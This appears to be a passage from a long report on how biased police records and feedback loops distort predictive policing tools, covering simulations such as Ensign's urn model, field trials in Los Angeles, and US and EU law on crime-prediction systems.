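The simulation leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or on reporting, and reporting rates in Bogotá are lower than in the United States. Akpinar and colleagues found no simple link between a district's wealth and the errors in its forecasts. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, so the results don't support the assumption that this kind of bias always harms the poor.

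### When officers misclassify crimes

Even after a victim calls, an officer has to decide what crime to record. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham argues that the effect of an officer's prejudice depends on whether he is dealing with a victim or a suspect. Brantingham co-founded PredPol, so he had a stake in the answer. A prejudiced officer may take a burglary less seriously when the victim is black and record it as vandalism, which lowers the area's estimated risk and may leave it with too few patrols. He may also record a black suspect's trespassing as burglary, which raises the estimate and may bring too many patrols.

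Brantingham then tested how much misclassification it takes to distort the earthquake formula. He removed or added between 2 and 20 per cent of crimes and checked whether the formula's estimates moved by more than one standard deviation, roughly the amount by which they would vary by chance. Adding crimes had a noticeable effect at 10 per cent, while removing them had one only when the proportion was substantial, according to the summary in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026).

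This is somewhat reassuring about occasional mistakes by individual officers, but it does not show that smaller biases are harmless. The software sends patrols to the highest-ranked boxes, so a box that barely made the list could drop off it if even a few of its records were consistently lost. The differences in reporting in Bogotá were also much larger than any in this test. Victims in Kennedy were more than twice as likely as those in Usaquén to go to the police.

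### How far serious crimes escape the problem

A police force might respond by forecasting only serious crimes, which victims are more likely to report. This can limit the distortion if police record most of these crimes in every area. If they record at least 80 per cent of some offence everywhere, the records can exaggerate the ratio of offences between two areas by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. If they record only 13 per cent in one area, the factor could be almost eight.

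Homicide probably passes this test, since most bodies are found. Car theft may come close, because owners usually need a police report to claim on their insurance. Police hear about a smaller share of other serious crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American survey from 2018 in which victims reported 63 per cent of robberies, 61 per cent of aggravated assaults and only 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. Low reporting would not distort the map if the rate were the same everywhere, but a national average doesn't show whether it is.

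An analyst also cannot guess the direction of the error. In one study that Akpinar and colleagues describe, victims were most likely to report an assault when both they and the attacker were black, and Brantingham notes that white Americans leave more crime unreported than black or Latino Americans. But in Milwaukee, residents of black neighbourhoods became much less likely to report crimes after news spread that police had beaten an unarmed black man, so a correction based on the earlier rates would have been wrong within weeks.

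Police can also misrecord a serious crime after someone reports it. Richardson and colleagues cite a newspaper investigation that found the Los Angeles police had misclassified serious assaults for eight years, hiding a 7 per cent rise in violent crime.

Calls for service have a further weakness, because callers have prejudices too. A resident may call the police about a black teenager who is only walking home. HunchLab's guide said that calls for service were free of enforcement bias, which is true only in the sense that the police did not initiate them. In 2018 the National Academies considered it an open question whether these calls are racially biased.

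The reply is weaker still for person-based tools, which need arrests to link a crime to a person. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* examined arrests for violent crime, which many evaluators consider a sounder measure than arrests in general. It found that whether black or white offenders were more likely to be arrested, and by how much, depended on the crime's characteristics. Arrest rates also varied widely between places and types of offence. Limiting a tool to violent crime may remove the worst of the distortion that drug arrests cause, but no single adjustment for race would correct the rest.

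### Evidence from outside the police

To tell the two worlds apart, someone has to learn about *N* from another source, such as a victim survey. If the survey finds about as many victims in area B as in area A, the city is probably in the first world, and if it finds twice as many in B, the city is probably in the second.

Surveys are rarely detailed enough for this. The main American one covers about 95,000 households but provides results only for the nation and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Even Bogotá's survey allowed only a partial correction. Akpinar and colleagues divided the model's forecast for each square by the reporting rate of its district. This gave many districts roughly the right number of hotspots, but often in the wrong squares, because it raised every forecast in a district by the same proportion. A full correction would need separate surveys of hundreds of small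 areas. Those surveys would also have to record where each crime happened, since surveys usually record only where the victim lives.

Victim surveys do not cover drug possession, but people sometimes admit to it. In Oakland, California, researchers used a national survey to estimate where people used drugs. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* shows their map beside one of police records. Estimated drug use extends across the city, whereas the records are concentrated in poorer and largely non-white areas. One objection is that the survey estimates where drug users live, not where they take or buy drugs. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group defends the work in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, replying that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing, and that people are more likely to possess drugs near home. That is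 reasonable, though it leaves the map less convincing for dealing.

For violence, hospitals and ambulance services keep records that do not depend on whether the victim called the police. Jorgensen and colleagues cite research that combined the two with police data to find lasting hotspots of violence. An analyst does not need a complete count of assaults to use them. Suppose the same proportion of assault victims in A and B need an ambulance. The ratio of ambulance calls is then an estimate of the ratio of assaults:

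recording bias = (records in B / records in A) / (ambulance calls in B / ambulance calls in A)

In the first world there might be 20 calls from each area, so the bias is 2/1, meaning that police record twice the share of offences in B that they do in A. In the second there might be 20 calls from A and 40 from B, so the bias is 2/2, or none. The method fails if people in one area avoid hospitals, perhaps because they fear that staff will call the police or charge them. It also cannot measure bias in burglary records.

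Search outcomes can help check officers' decisions for bias. If police find drugs in 30 per cent of the white drivers' cars they search and 10 per cent of the black drivers', they are probably searching black drivers on weaker suspicion, and the resulting arrests will overstate black drivers' share of drug offences. Equal success rates would be less informative. Police might search white drivers only when they smell cannabis, but search black drivers either when they smell it or on a vague hunch. If the black drivers searched because of the smell carried drugs more often than the white drivers did, the overall success rates could match even though police used different standards. The check also requires police to record searches that find nothing.

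### Using a forecast to study the police

Victor Rotaru and his co-authors, who built the University of Chicago forecasting tool in 2022, used prediction to examine police enforcement. They divided the city into small squares and tracked violent crimes, property crimes and arrests separately. Their model learned how events in one place tended to precede events in others. When they raised the crime rate slightly in the model, it predicted more arrests in wealthier neighbourhoods and fewer in poorer ones, a pattern they called enforcement bias.

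This avoids part of the two-worlds problem because it examines how arrests vary with recorded crime, and the police have counts of both. Nobody can calculate from police data alone what share of offences the police record. Arrests are a good measure of what officers did, even though they are a poor proxy for offences.

The method still cannot detect crimes that police failed to record, and these can make enforcement look better than it is. Suppose a poor area has 100 assaults, of which police record 50 and make arrests for ten. The arrest rate is 20 per cent. If officers had turned away half of those 50 victims and made the same ten arrests, it would be 40 per cent. The pattern in Chicago may also have other causes. Witnesses in poor neighbourhoods may be less willing to talk to detectives, for example, and the model cannot distinguish that from neglect. Rotaru and his co-authors found a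 good reason to investigate how Chicago deploys its officers, but they did not prove why arrests fell.

### What an explanation contributes

An explanation can show an auditor which police records a score depends on, and therefore which ones to check. The inputs to Chicago's list included the number of times a person had been shot, his arrests for drugs and whether the police considered him a gang member. If a young man's high score came mainly from having been shot twice, hospital records could confirm the shootings, and biased policing would have had little effect on the score. If it came mainly from drug arrests, an auditor should ask how often officers search people on his street and how the arrests compare with surveys of drug use. She could also recalculate the score without the drug arrests. Zilka and colleagues suggest that designers give less weight to arrests for offences such as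 drug possession, where the chance of arrest may differ greatly between groups.

A published formula is more useful for measuring how biased police records affect a tool's scores than an explanation of one person's score. Zilka and colleagues could estimate the bias in four tools because they knew the formulas and could calculate scores for thousands of people. They had to leave out COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Richardson and colleagues had trouble tracing biased records into particular tools because police forces and companies disclosed so little about the data they used. Neither team could have learned from disclosure how much crime went unrecorded, but without it, researchers cannot work out how much the missing crimes affect a score, even with a good survey of victims.

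## How feedback loops change the argument

Newer data can make a police force's biased records worse, even though the force might hope it will gradually correct them. When a forecast sends officers to a street, they find crimes there that they would otherwise have missed, and the new records raise the next forecast for that street. This feedback loop involves the police as well as the software. Researchers have studied it mostly in PredPol, because its makers published their formula.

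### A formula anyone can follow

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the earthquake formula in full. For each box on the map:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + sum over past incidents *i* in box *n* of: θ × ω × e^(−ω × (t − tᵢ))

λₙ(t) is the rate of incidents the software predicts in box *n* at time *t*, and μₙ is the box's base rate, which stays the same from day to day. Each past incident has a time tᵢ, so t − tᵢ is how long ago it happened. θ is the average number of further incidents that one incident leads to, ω sets how quickly that effect fades, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

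Suppose a box has a base rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A burglary adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the rate on the day it happens, and half that, 0.015, a week later. A box with one burglary today and another a week ago therefore has an expected rate of 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.015 = 0.065. The boxes with the highest rates go on the officers' map. Anyone with a calculator can check the sum, and it needs no separate explanation because it includes each past burglary's contribution as a visible term.

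The formula doesn't account for where the police have been. A burglary reported by a victim and a drug deal that an officer happened to see would count the same. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays one explanation of why this approach works for earthquakes but not for crime. Seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens, while patrols can be in only a few places at once.

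An officer's discovery also affects the forecast in two ways. It adds a contribution that fades within weeks, and it raises the base rate, μₙ, when the software next estimates that rate from several months of records. The base rate stays higher until the record of the discovery is too old for the software to use.

### One officer and two areas

To find out where such a loop leads, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced it to a game with coloured balls:

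1. An urn holds a red ball for each past record in area A and a black ball for each one in area B.
2. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The officer in the game goes more often to areas with more records. That seems reasonable, since the aim is for an area with 60 per cent of the crime to get 60 per cent of the patrols. He has no prejudices and finds crime at its true rate wherever he goes.

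Suppose first that the two areas have the same amount of crime. They should get equal patrols, but nothing in the game pushes the split towards a half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the areas will end up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, perhaps because police used to concentrate on area A, the split will probably always stay within ten percentage points of 60 to 40. The force collects more and more data without learning that the areas have the same amount of crime, which it would discover if an officer chose the area each morning by tossing a fair coin.

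Suppose that a visit has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a crime in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B. In proportion to these rates, area B should get 52.4 per cent of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it gets all of them. If the officer starts by dividing 1,000 visits equally, he will find about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. Area B then has more than half the balls and gets more than half the visits, which widens the gap in discoveries. Even when B has 80 per cent of the balls, it receives about 81.5 per cent of the new ones, so its share keeps rising.

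The long-run result can take a very long time to appear, though. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, area B's share would typically reach 60 per cent only after about 14,000 discoveries, which would take more than 350 years at one visit a day. The proof shows which way the patrols drift, but it isn't a forecast for any police department.

The drift is faster when the areas differ more and when old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues tested this with drug-crime figures from Oakland, California, giving each ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. In one test, police had recorded 609 past incidents in one area and 7 in the other, although a survey-based estimate put daily drug use in the first at only about 1.6 times that in the second. Based on that estimate, the first area should have received 61 per cent of the patrols, but its share moved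 towards 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

### Adding victims' reports

Ensign and colleagues then added reported incidents to the urn. These come from both areas wherever the officer is. Area A's share of the patrols then settles at:

share of A = ν − √(ν² − w_r × r_A / Δ)

where:

Δ = w_d × (d_B − d_A)

ν = ½ + w_r × (r_A + r_B) / (2Δ)

Here *d* and *r* are the rates of discovered and reported incidents in each area. The weights w_d and w_r set how much each kind of record counts, and they add up to 1. Δ is the weighted difference between the discovery rates, and ν is only shorthand.

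If discoveries and reports both have the same rates of 10 and 11 per cent, and discovered incidents have a weight of 0.9, then Δ is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and ν is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.21 / 0.018 = 1.667. The last term, w_r × r_A / Δ, is 0.01 / 0.009 = 1.111. Area A's share is therefore 1.667 − √(2.778 − 1.111) = 0.376, or 37.6 per cent, when it should be 47.6 per cent.

The table gives area A's share for several weights, and for a second case in which area B has twice as much crime as A:

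| Weight of discovered incidents | A at 10%, B at 11% | A at 10%, B at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the correct share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 0.9 | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 1.0% |

With equal weights and similar crime rates, area A loses just over one percentage point, which few forces would notice. The feedback loop becomes serious when nearly all the records come from crimes that officers discover themselves. A burglary tool that relies on victims' calls is therefore near the top of the table, and a tool that forecasts drug possession is near the bottom.

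When discovered incidents have a weight of 0.9, area A loses about a fifth of its proper share if the areas are similar, but nearly three-quarters if B has twice the crime. The second case is more worrying for a police chief because, as Ensign and colleagues point out, forecasts are most useful when areas differ and police have a reason to treat them differently.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate. If reporting varied as much as it did in Bogotá, using the calls to allocate patrols would shift them towards the wrong split between areas.

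### Correcting the inputs

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't change the software's formula. The police force leaves some of the crimes its officers discover out of the data it gives the software, and it leaves out a larger share in places where it sends more patrols.

If area A gets 90 of every 100 police visits, area B gets 10, and one visit in ten turns up a crime in either area, officers will find on average nine crimes in A and one in B. If the force then keeps each crime found in A with a probability of 10 per cent and each one found in B with a probability of 90 per cent, it will keep an average of 0.9 crimes from each area, and the data the software receives will show no difference between them. Statisticians make a similar correction when a survey has interviewed too many people from one group, by giving each of those people less weight.

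Victims' reports need a smaller adjustment because they don't depend on where the officer went. Reports from the area he did not visit get full weight, to make up for the incidents he could not discover there.

The simulations covered only two areas at a time and used PredPol's formula, retrained each day on the previous 180 days of Oakland data. Uncorrected forecasts varied widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the right split between the two areas. The correction kept them fluctuating around that split, though they were still noisy.

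The correction matters to the debate over explainability because it works equally well on a model nobody can read. The force needs to know how likely it was to send officers to each place and which records came from what those officers found, but not how the software turns records into forecasts.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that officers search equally hard everywhere. If officers stop twice as many people per hour in area A as in area B, they may find twice as many drugs per visit, and the correction will treat that difference as a difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues accept that the correction may fail once discoveries and reports no longer follow the true crime rates.

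### Simulated cities

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the Oakland drug study described earlier, prompted much of this work. Lum and Isaac also ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug records to see which places it would have flagged on each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

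That result involved no feedback, because the forecasts had no effect on the records. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac simulated the year again and added 20 per cent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The gap between the forecasts for those places and the lower forecasts for the rest of the city kept growing. But the 20 per cent was an assumption, because nobody had measured how much more drug crime Oakland's officers would find if they spent longer in an area.

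In response to the objection that PredPol did not use drug offences, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) said that health surveys provide an independent estimate of drug crime, and that the National Institute of Justice had just asked contest entrants to forecast it. The group also argued that the feedback loop would make even perfectly representative records unrepresentative. This is right if extra patrols produce extra records, which is much more likely for drug possession than for burglary.

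In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) tested the claim about representative records. They scattered invented crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so every square was equally dangerous. The simulated police normally recorded 30 per cent of crimes, but recorded a larger share where PredPol's formula sent them. Hotspots appeared in the records by the tenth simulated day. A square with a few extra crimes by chance attracted officers, who recorded more of what happened there, and the formula kept marking the square after its crime had returned to normal.

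When Chapman and colleagues ran the formula without letting patrols affect the records, no hotspots formed, and the formula correctly treated the crimes as random. This is the clearest evidence that the cause of the loop lies outside the formula. Chapman and colleagues nevertheless present their results as proof that the choice of model can create bias by itself. Semsar and colleagues object that the experiment changed the data reaching the model but not the model. Their objection is the stronger argument, though a formula that weights recent incidents heavily may well respond more strongly to the data a loop produces.

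Chapman and colleagues also found that the loop did not develop when patrols added little to the share of crimes police already recorded. In that case, the squares did not separate into two groups. A more realistic test, with crime levels based on police data for Kent, in south-east England, was inconclusive because each square had so few crimes.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) examined which conditions matter most. It reused the forecasting model and synthetic crime data that Akpinar and colleagues had used for Bogotá, added the effect of patrols on the records, and ran the simulation with 105 combinations of assumptions. On average, its measure of how unequally police treated the districts rose from 0.7 to 21.5 per cent. The share of incidents that police discovered outside the hotspots accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in unfairness, while the share they discovered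 inside the hotspots accounted for only about 5 per cent. *FairSense* concludes that sending some officers to other areas might make the system fairer over time.

### Prediction against hotspot maps in Baltimore

Police who give up predictive software still have to decide where to patrol, and many will go back to hotspot maps. These maps also depend on police records, so they can produce feedback loops too. Semsar and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of Baltimore that used the city's 2019 crime records.

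The researchers compared PredPol's formula with two kinds of hotspot map, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on at least a year's. The eight simulation settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether victims reported any crimes, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each simulation lasted 300 days, and the researchers ran each setting 20 times. Each officer in a neighbourhood had an even chance of detecting any crime there, and the detected crimes went into the next day's data.

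Averaged over the 300 days, patrols directed by PredPol's formula detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. The formula also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police that black and white neighbourhoods received in five settings, and in six once the researchers allowed for each neighbourhood's crime. A city that replaced it with a hotspot map because of concern about racial bias could have made the bias worse, at least for the first year.

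However, inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in three under the map with the longer history. By the last day, the longer-history map was detecting the most crime in six settings. PredPol might therefore have lost its lead in a longer simulation, but Semsar and colleagues did not extend theirs, because changes in actual crime would have become hard to separate from the effects of the feedback loop.

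The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. When PredPol's formula used only aggravated assaults, patrols drifted towards black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they drifted in most settings towards white neighbourhoods, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, but the drift towards white neighbourhoods shows that a feedback loop does not always increase the bias people expect.

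Semsar and colleagues found that the racial gap shrank over time in some settings, but only where patrols had started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. If the trend had continued, the gap would have closed and then reopened in the opposite direction. An auditor who examined the tool around the time the gap closed would have found almost no racial difference.

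The simulation has large gaps. It treats recorded crimes as all crimes, gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumes that patrols never prevent crime, so it is better evidence about how the methods compare than about what would happen in Baltimore.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

The researchers who developed PredPol answered the simulations with evidence from real patrols. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the randomised trial in Los Angeles to compare arrests on days when the formula directed patrols with arrests on days when the crime analyst did. If the formula was leading officers to arrest more black and Latino people, there should have been more of those arrests on the formula's days.

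Across the three divisions, the racial make-up of arrests differed between the analyst's days and the formula's days by no more than chance could explain, and the total number of arrests was about the same. In the Foothill division, for example, police arrested 117 black people on the analyst's days and 118 on the formula's.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on the analyst's days to 326 on the formula's. The formula's boxes also contained two to three times as much reported crime. The ratio of arrests to crimes was about the same in two divisions, but in Foothill it was 8.5 per cent on the formula's days, compared with 14.9 per cent on the analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues take this to mean that officers made more arrests because the formula had sent them to places with more crime.

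This is the best field evidence against the claim that the software immediately makes arrests more racially unequal. It is less informative about feedback loops because the formula used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, for which Ensign's urn model also predicts a weak loop. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a force uses the method for arrests or for crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

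The trial also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only 1.6 per cent of them are arrests. Brantingham and colleagues think it improbable that stops rose without arrests rising too, but they could not check. They also could not tell whether arrests were already biased under both methods, because they looked only for a difference between the two.

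In the Southwest division, arrests of black people inside the boxes rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at 6. The difference in the racial make-up of arrests across the three divisions was not statistically significant, but with so few white people arrested, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Finally, the design was poorly suited to detecting a loop. The same divisions switched between the two maps from day to day, so crimes that officers recorded on one of the formula's days could influence the analyst's map later in the week. A loop would have affected both kinds of day, so comparing them would have hidden much of its effect. Semsar and colleagues also note that the study did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over a long period.

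### When patrols prevent the crimes they look for

Defenders of the software point out that the simulations assume patrols discover crimes but never deter them. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh in which police made only four arrests in 20,000 hotspot patrols, while serious violent crime fell. Such patrols would have added hardly any discovered crimes to the records.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured both effects in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes the software forecast. The software kept generating boxes from the old list, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that were generated afterwards but not shown to them.

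Delivering a box to officers prevented about three serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that crime moved to neighboring areas. There was also some evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Racial gaps in arrests widened for serious violent crime because arrests of white people fell. They also widened for traffic incidents, seemingly because officers arrested more black people, though the evidence is weaker.

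Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast. A patrol that finds a traffic offence adds a record, so a tool that used traffic offences would send more officers to the same place. A patrol that deters a burglary leaves one fewer record, so the forecast for that box falls. Officers may then leave a street because their patrols worked, and the burglars may come back. This second kind of loop still gives the police a false picture of where the danger is, even though it does not reinforce itself.

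These findings are consistent with those from Los Angeles. Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri compared places officers were told to patrol with places they were not. More patrols could widen racial gaps whichever method police used to choose the places.

Risk scores for individuals may also produce feedback loops, though none of these studies tested for them. Ensign and colleagues expect similar problems because data on reoffending cover only released prisoners. Probation could add another loop if a high score leads to closer supervision, which gives staff and police more chances to catch the person committing a minor offence. A conviction would then raise their next score and enter the data for the next version of the tool.

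### Why a readable formula can still run away

PredPol's formula is about as interpretable as a forecasting model can be, but in the simulations it still sent police back to the same places because they had been there before. Replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one would not have prevented this, because the loop depends on how officers respond to the forecast and how the crimes they find enter the data, neither of which is in the formula.

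An explanation also describes a single moment. On the first day, the explanation for a box might be three burglaries that victims reported. A year later, it might be nine drug offences that officers found while patrolling the box. Both explanations would be complete and correct. A sergeant with only one morning's map could not detect a feedback loop, because that requires comparing the two explanations and checking where officers had patrolled in between.

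This weakens the case for explanations as a safeguard, but it does not support judging tools by their results instead, because the feedback loop itself could improve a tool's score on recorded crime.

One great advantage of the published formula was that outsiders could study it. Lum and Isaac ran it on Oakland's records, Chapman and colleagues fed it random crimes, and Semsar and colleagues tested it in Baltimore, all without the company's software. PredPol was one of the few companies to publish its method, and HRDAG thanked the scientists behind it for letting other researchers evaluate it. A police force that buys a rival's secret product has no comparable research to consult.

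These studies were possible more because PredPol's formula was published than because it was simple. Researchers with access to a random forest could test it the same way, by feeding it invented crimes and watching for hotspots. Ensign's urn model does not even use PredPol's formula. But a one-line formula is easy to rebuild from a journal article, whereas outsiders can rarely test a complex model unless its owner cooperates. The published version may also differ from the product, so a thorough check even of PredPol would require the software that officers use.

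### The records that would expose a loop

A police force could find out whether it has a feedback loop by keeping and disclosing a few records that have little to do with the tool's formula.

The most basic record is a log of where patrols went and for how long. Keeping one need not be difficult, since officers in the Los Angeles trial used their car computers to register when they entered and left each box. An analyst can then divide the number of crimes officers discovered by their patrol hours. If one area had three times as many discoveries as another but also three times the patrol hours, the extra discoveries are not evidence that it has more crime. The log will not show how hard officers searched, so it should also include stops and searches that found nothing.

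The force should also mark every record as a reported or a discovered incident. Researchers could then run the forecast twice, with and without the discovered incidents. If the two maps are nearly the same, a runaway loop is unlikely. If many boxes disappear when the discovered incidents are removed, those boxes depend on where police have already been. SKALA would probably do well on this test, because most recorded burglaries are reported incidents.

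Each time the software re-estimates its formula, the force should save the data it used, the new settings and the resulting map, so that auditors can track changes over time. For PredPol's formula, an auditor could check whether the base rate μₙ had risen faster in heavily patrolled boxes than in similar boxes that just missed the list. With an opaque model, the auditor could run the old and new versions on the same records and compare the maps. When the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published *Bias in algorithms*, which includes a case study of this kind of loop, the agency's director called for algorithms to be assessed for bias both before and during use. The Baltimore results support this, because a check on the first day would have missed the growing inequality between neighbourhoods.

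The strongest test is to assign some patrols at random. A force might send officers to a few boxes that the software did not choose and skip a few that it did. Patrolling the unchosen boxes shows how much crime officers find in places the forecasts ignore, which was the most influential factor in the simulations by She and colleagues. Skipping chosen boxes shows whether a patrol raises or lowers the number of records. Jabri could measure this effect only because the software happened to keep producing boxes that nobody used.

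Random patrols will put some officers on quiet streets while a burglary happens on a busy one. They also take a long time to produce enough data. If patrols prevent only three crimes per 1,000 boxes, a force that left out ten boxes in each of three daily shifts would have about 11,000 to study after a year, and could expect a difference of about 33 crimes. A small force might never collect enough data to be sure, but it could still avoid the worst of the feedback problem by keeping drug, traffic and other officer-discovered offences out of the forecast.

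## What laws and police rules require, and what they leave out

Few laws require police to keep the records that would expose a feedback loop. Most rules on crime prediction cover what officials must tell the person scored or what a supplier must tell the police, and many have exceptions for investigations, trade secrets or national security. The rules are also much stricter for tools that score people than for patrol maps.

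### American courts and legislatures

In the leading American case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a risk score whose weights were a trade secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sent him to prison mentioned his high COMPAS scores, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge them without knowing the weights. The court disagreed, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the public records behind the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

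The court did limit how judges may use scores. A score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report to the judge that contains a COMPAS score must also include written warnings that the weights are secret, that the score is based on data about groups, that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority defendants too high, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

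The warnings that State v. Loomis requires are much the same in every case, so a judge who reads that the score may be too high for black defendants still cannot tell whether it is too high for a particular defendant. A defendant in Glenn Rodríguez's position could find a wrong answer on his form but could not show how much it changed his score. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

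Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk tools goes much further. It lets the public inspect and test the records used to build and validate a tool. A defendant may review all the data and calculations behind his own score, and neither the tool's builder nor its user may claim trade secrecy to block a request for evidence in a criminal case. This gives a defendant everything the argument from contestation requires. But the law covers only tools used before trial, so it would not help a prisoner facing a parole board.

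Other legislatures require publication without giving defendants such a clear right. California's pretrial agencies must publish their tools' questions, scoring and weights, and validate the tools at least every three years. In 2018, Congress required the Justice Department to publish its risk assessment system for federal prisoners, a points table called PATTERN.

Most rules on place-based tools have come from cities. A 2020 ordinance in Santa Cruz, California, bars police from using predictive policing without the city council's approval. The council may approve it only if it finds that the technology and its data meet peer-reviewed scientific standards, protect civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. This requires evidence about data and effects, so police could not meet the standard just by explaining their forecasts.

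### What the European Union bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text, with the latest changes marked.

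The EU's AI Act bans tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission assumes the ban covers, for example, software that predicts terrorism from a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It says the ban likely also covers a police tool that rates a child as risky because a sibling or friend has a high score. Police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact about the person's conduct, because the Commission says any additional elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful".

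A tool such as RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons use on people already convicted, is probably lawful because a criminal record is more than a token fact. Chicago's list would have been a harder case, since it combined a resident's social network with his arrests and the times he had been shot. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the ban differently.

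Patrol maps are generally outside the ban because they do not assess an individual. The Commission's examples of permitted tools include software that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime. But if a system uses an area's score to profile someone who lives there, the Commission treats it as person-based. SKALA could lawfully mark a quarter for burglary, but a program that raised a resident's risk score because of that mark might be illegal. The ban does not cover an officer who sees the mark and decides for himself that a man in the quarter looks suspicious.

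The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not explain where police work ends and national security begins. A system supplied for both purposes must comply. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but about a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that none had announced any action under it.

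### Duties for high-risk tools

Police tools that assess individuals and fall outside the ban generally count as high-risk under the Act. The supplier must design the system so that the police can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe known risks to people's rights. They need only describe features that help explain an output "where applicable", so the Act does not require an interpretable model or even a post hoc explanation. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

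The duties on data address some of the faults that an explanation may not reveal. Suppliers must record where the data came from and what the data are supposed to measure, and look for gaps and biases. A company that used rearrest as a proxy for reoffending would have to write that assumption down, and a supervisor could then ask what share of offences lead to arrest. Suppliers must pay particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a high-risk system keeps learning after it goes into service, they must reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible.

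These duties do not seem to cover patrol maps either. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes predicting who will offend or become a victim, profiling suspects and judging the reliability of evidence, but it does not mention forecasting where crime will happen. Another entry covers dispatching police to emergencies, which is different from planning patrols. The EU's only explicit rule on feedback loops therefore probably does not apply to patrol maps, the kind of tool for which researchers have the best evidence of such loops.

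A very simple person-based tool might also fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and a points table that officials wrote by hand may not meet that definition. A prisoner could easily follow such a table, but if the Act didn't cover it, he would have no right under the Act to know that the board had used it.

Most of the information the Act requires goes to police and supervising authorities. This is a weakness if, as the Dutch experiments suggest, officers readily accept advice that matches their own judgement. A police force must assess a high-risk tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to the supervising authority. If the force built the tool itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, where only supervisory staff with security clearance may see them. Researchers could not use these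 documents to test the tool in the way they tested PredPol's published formula.

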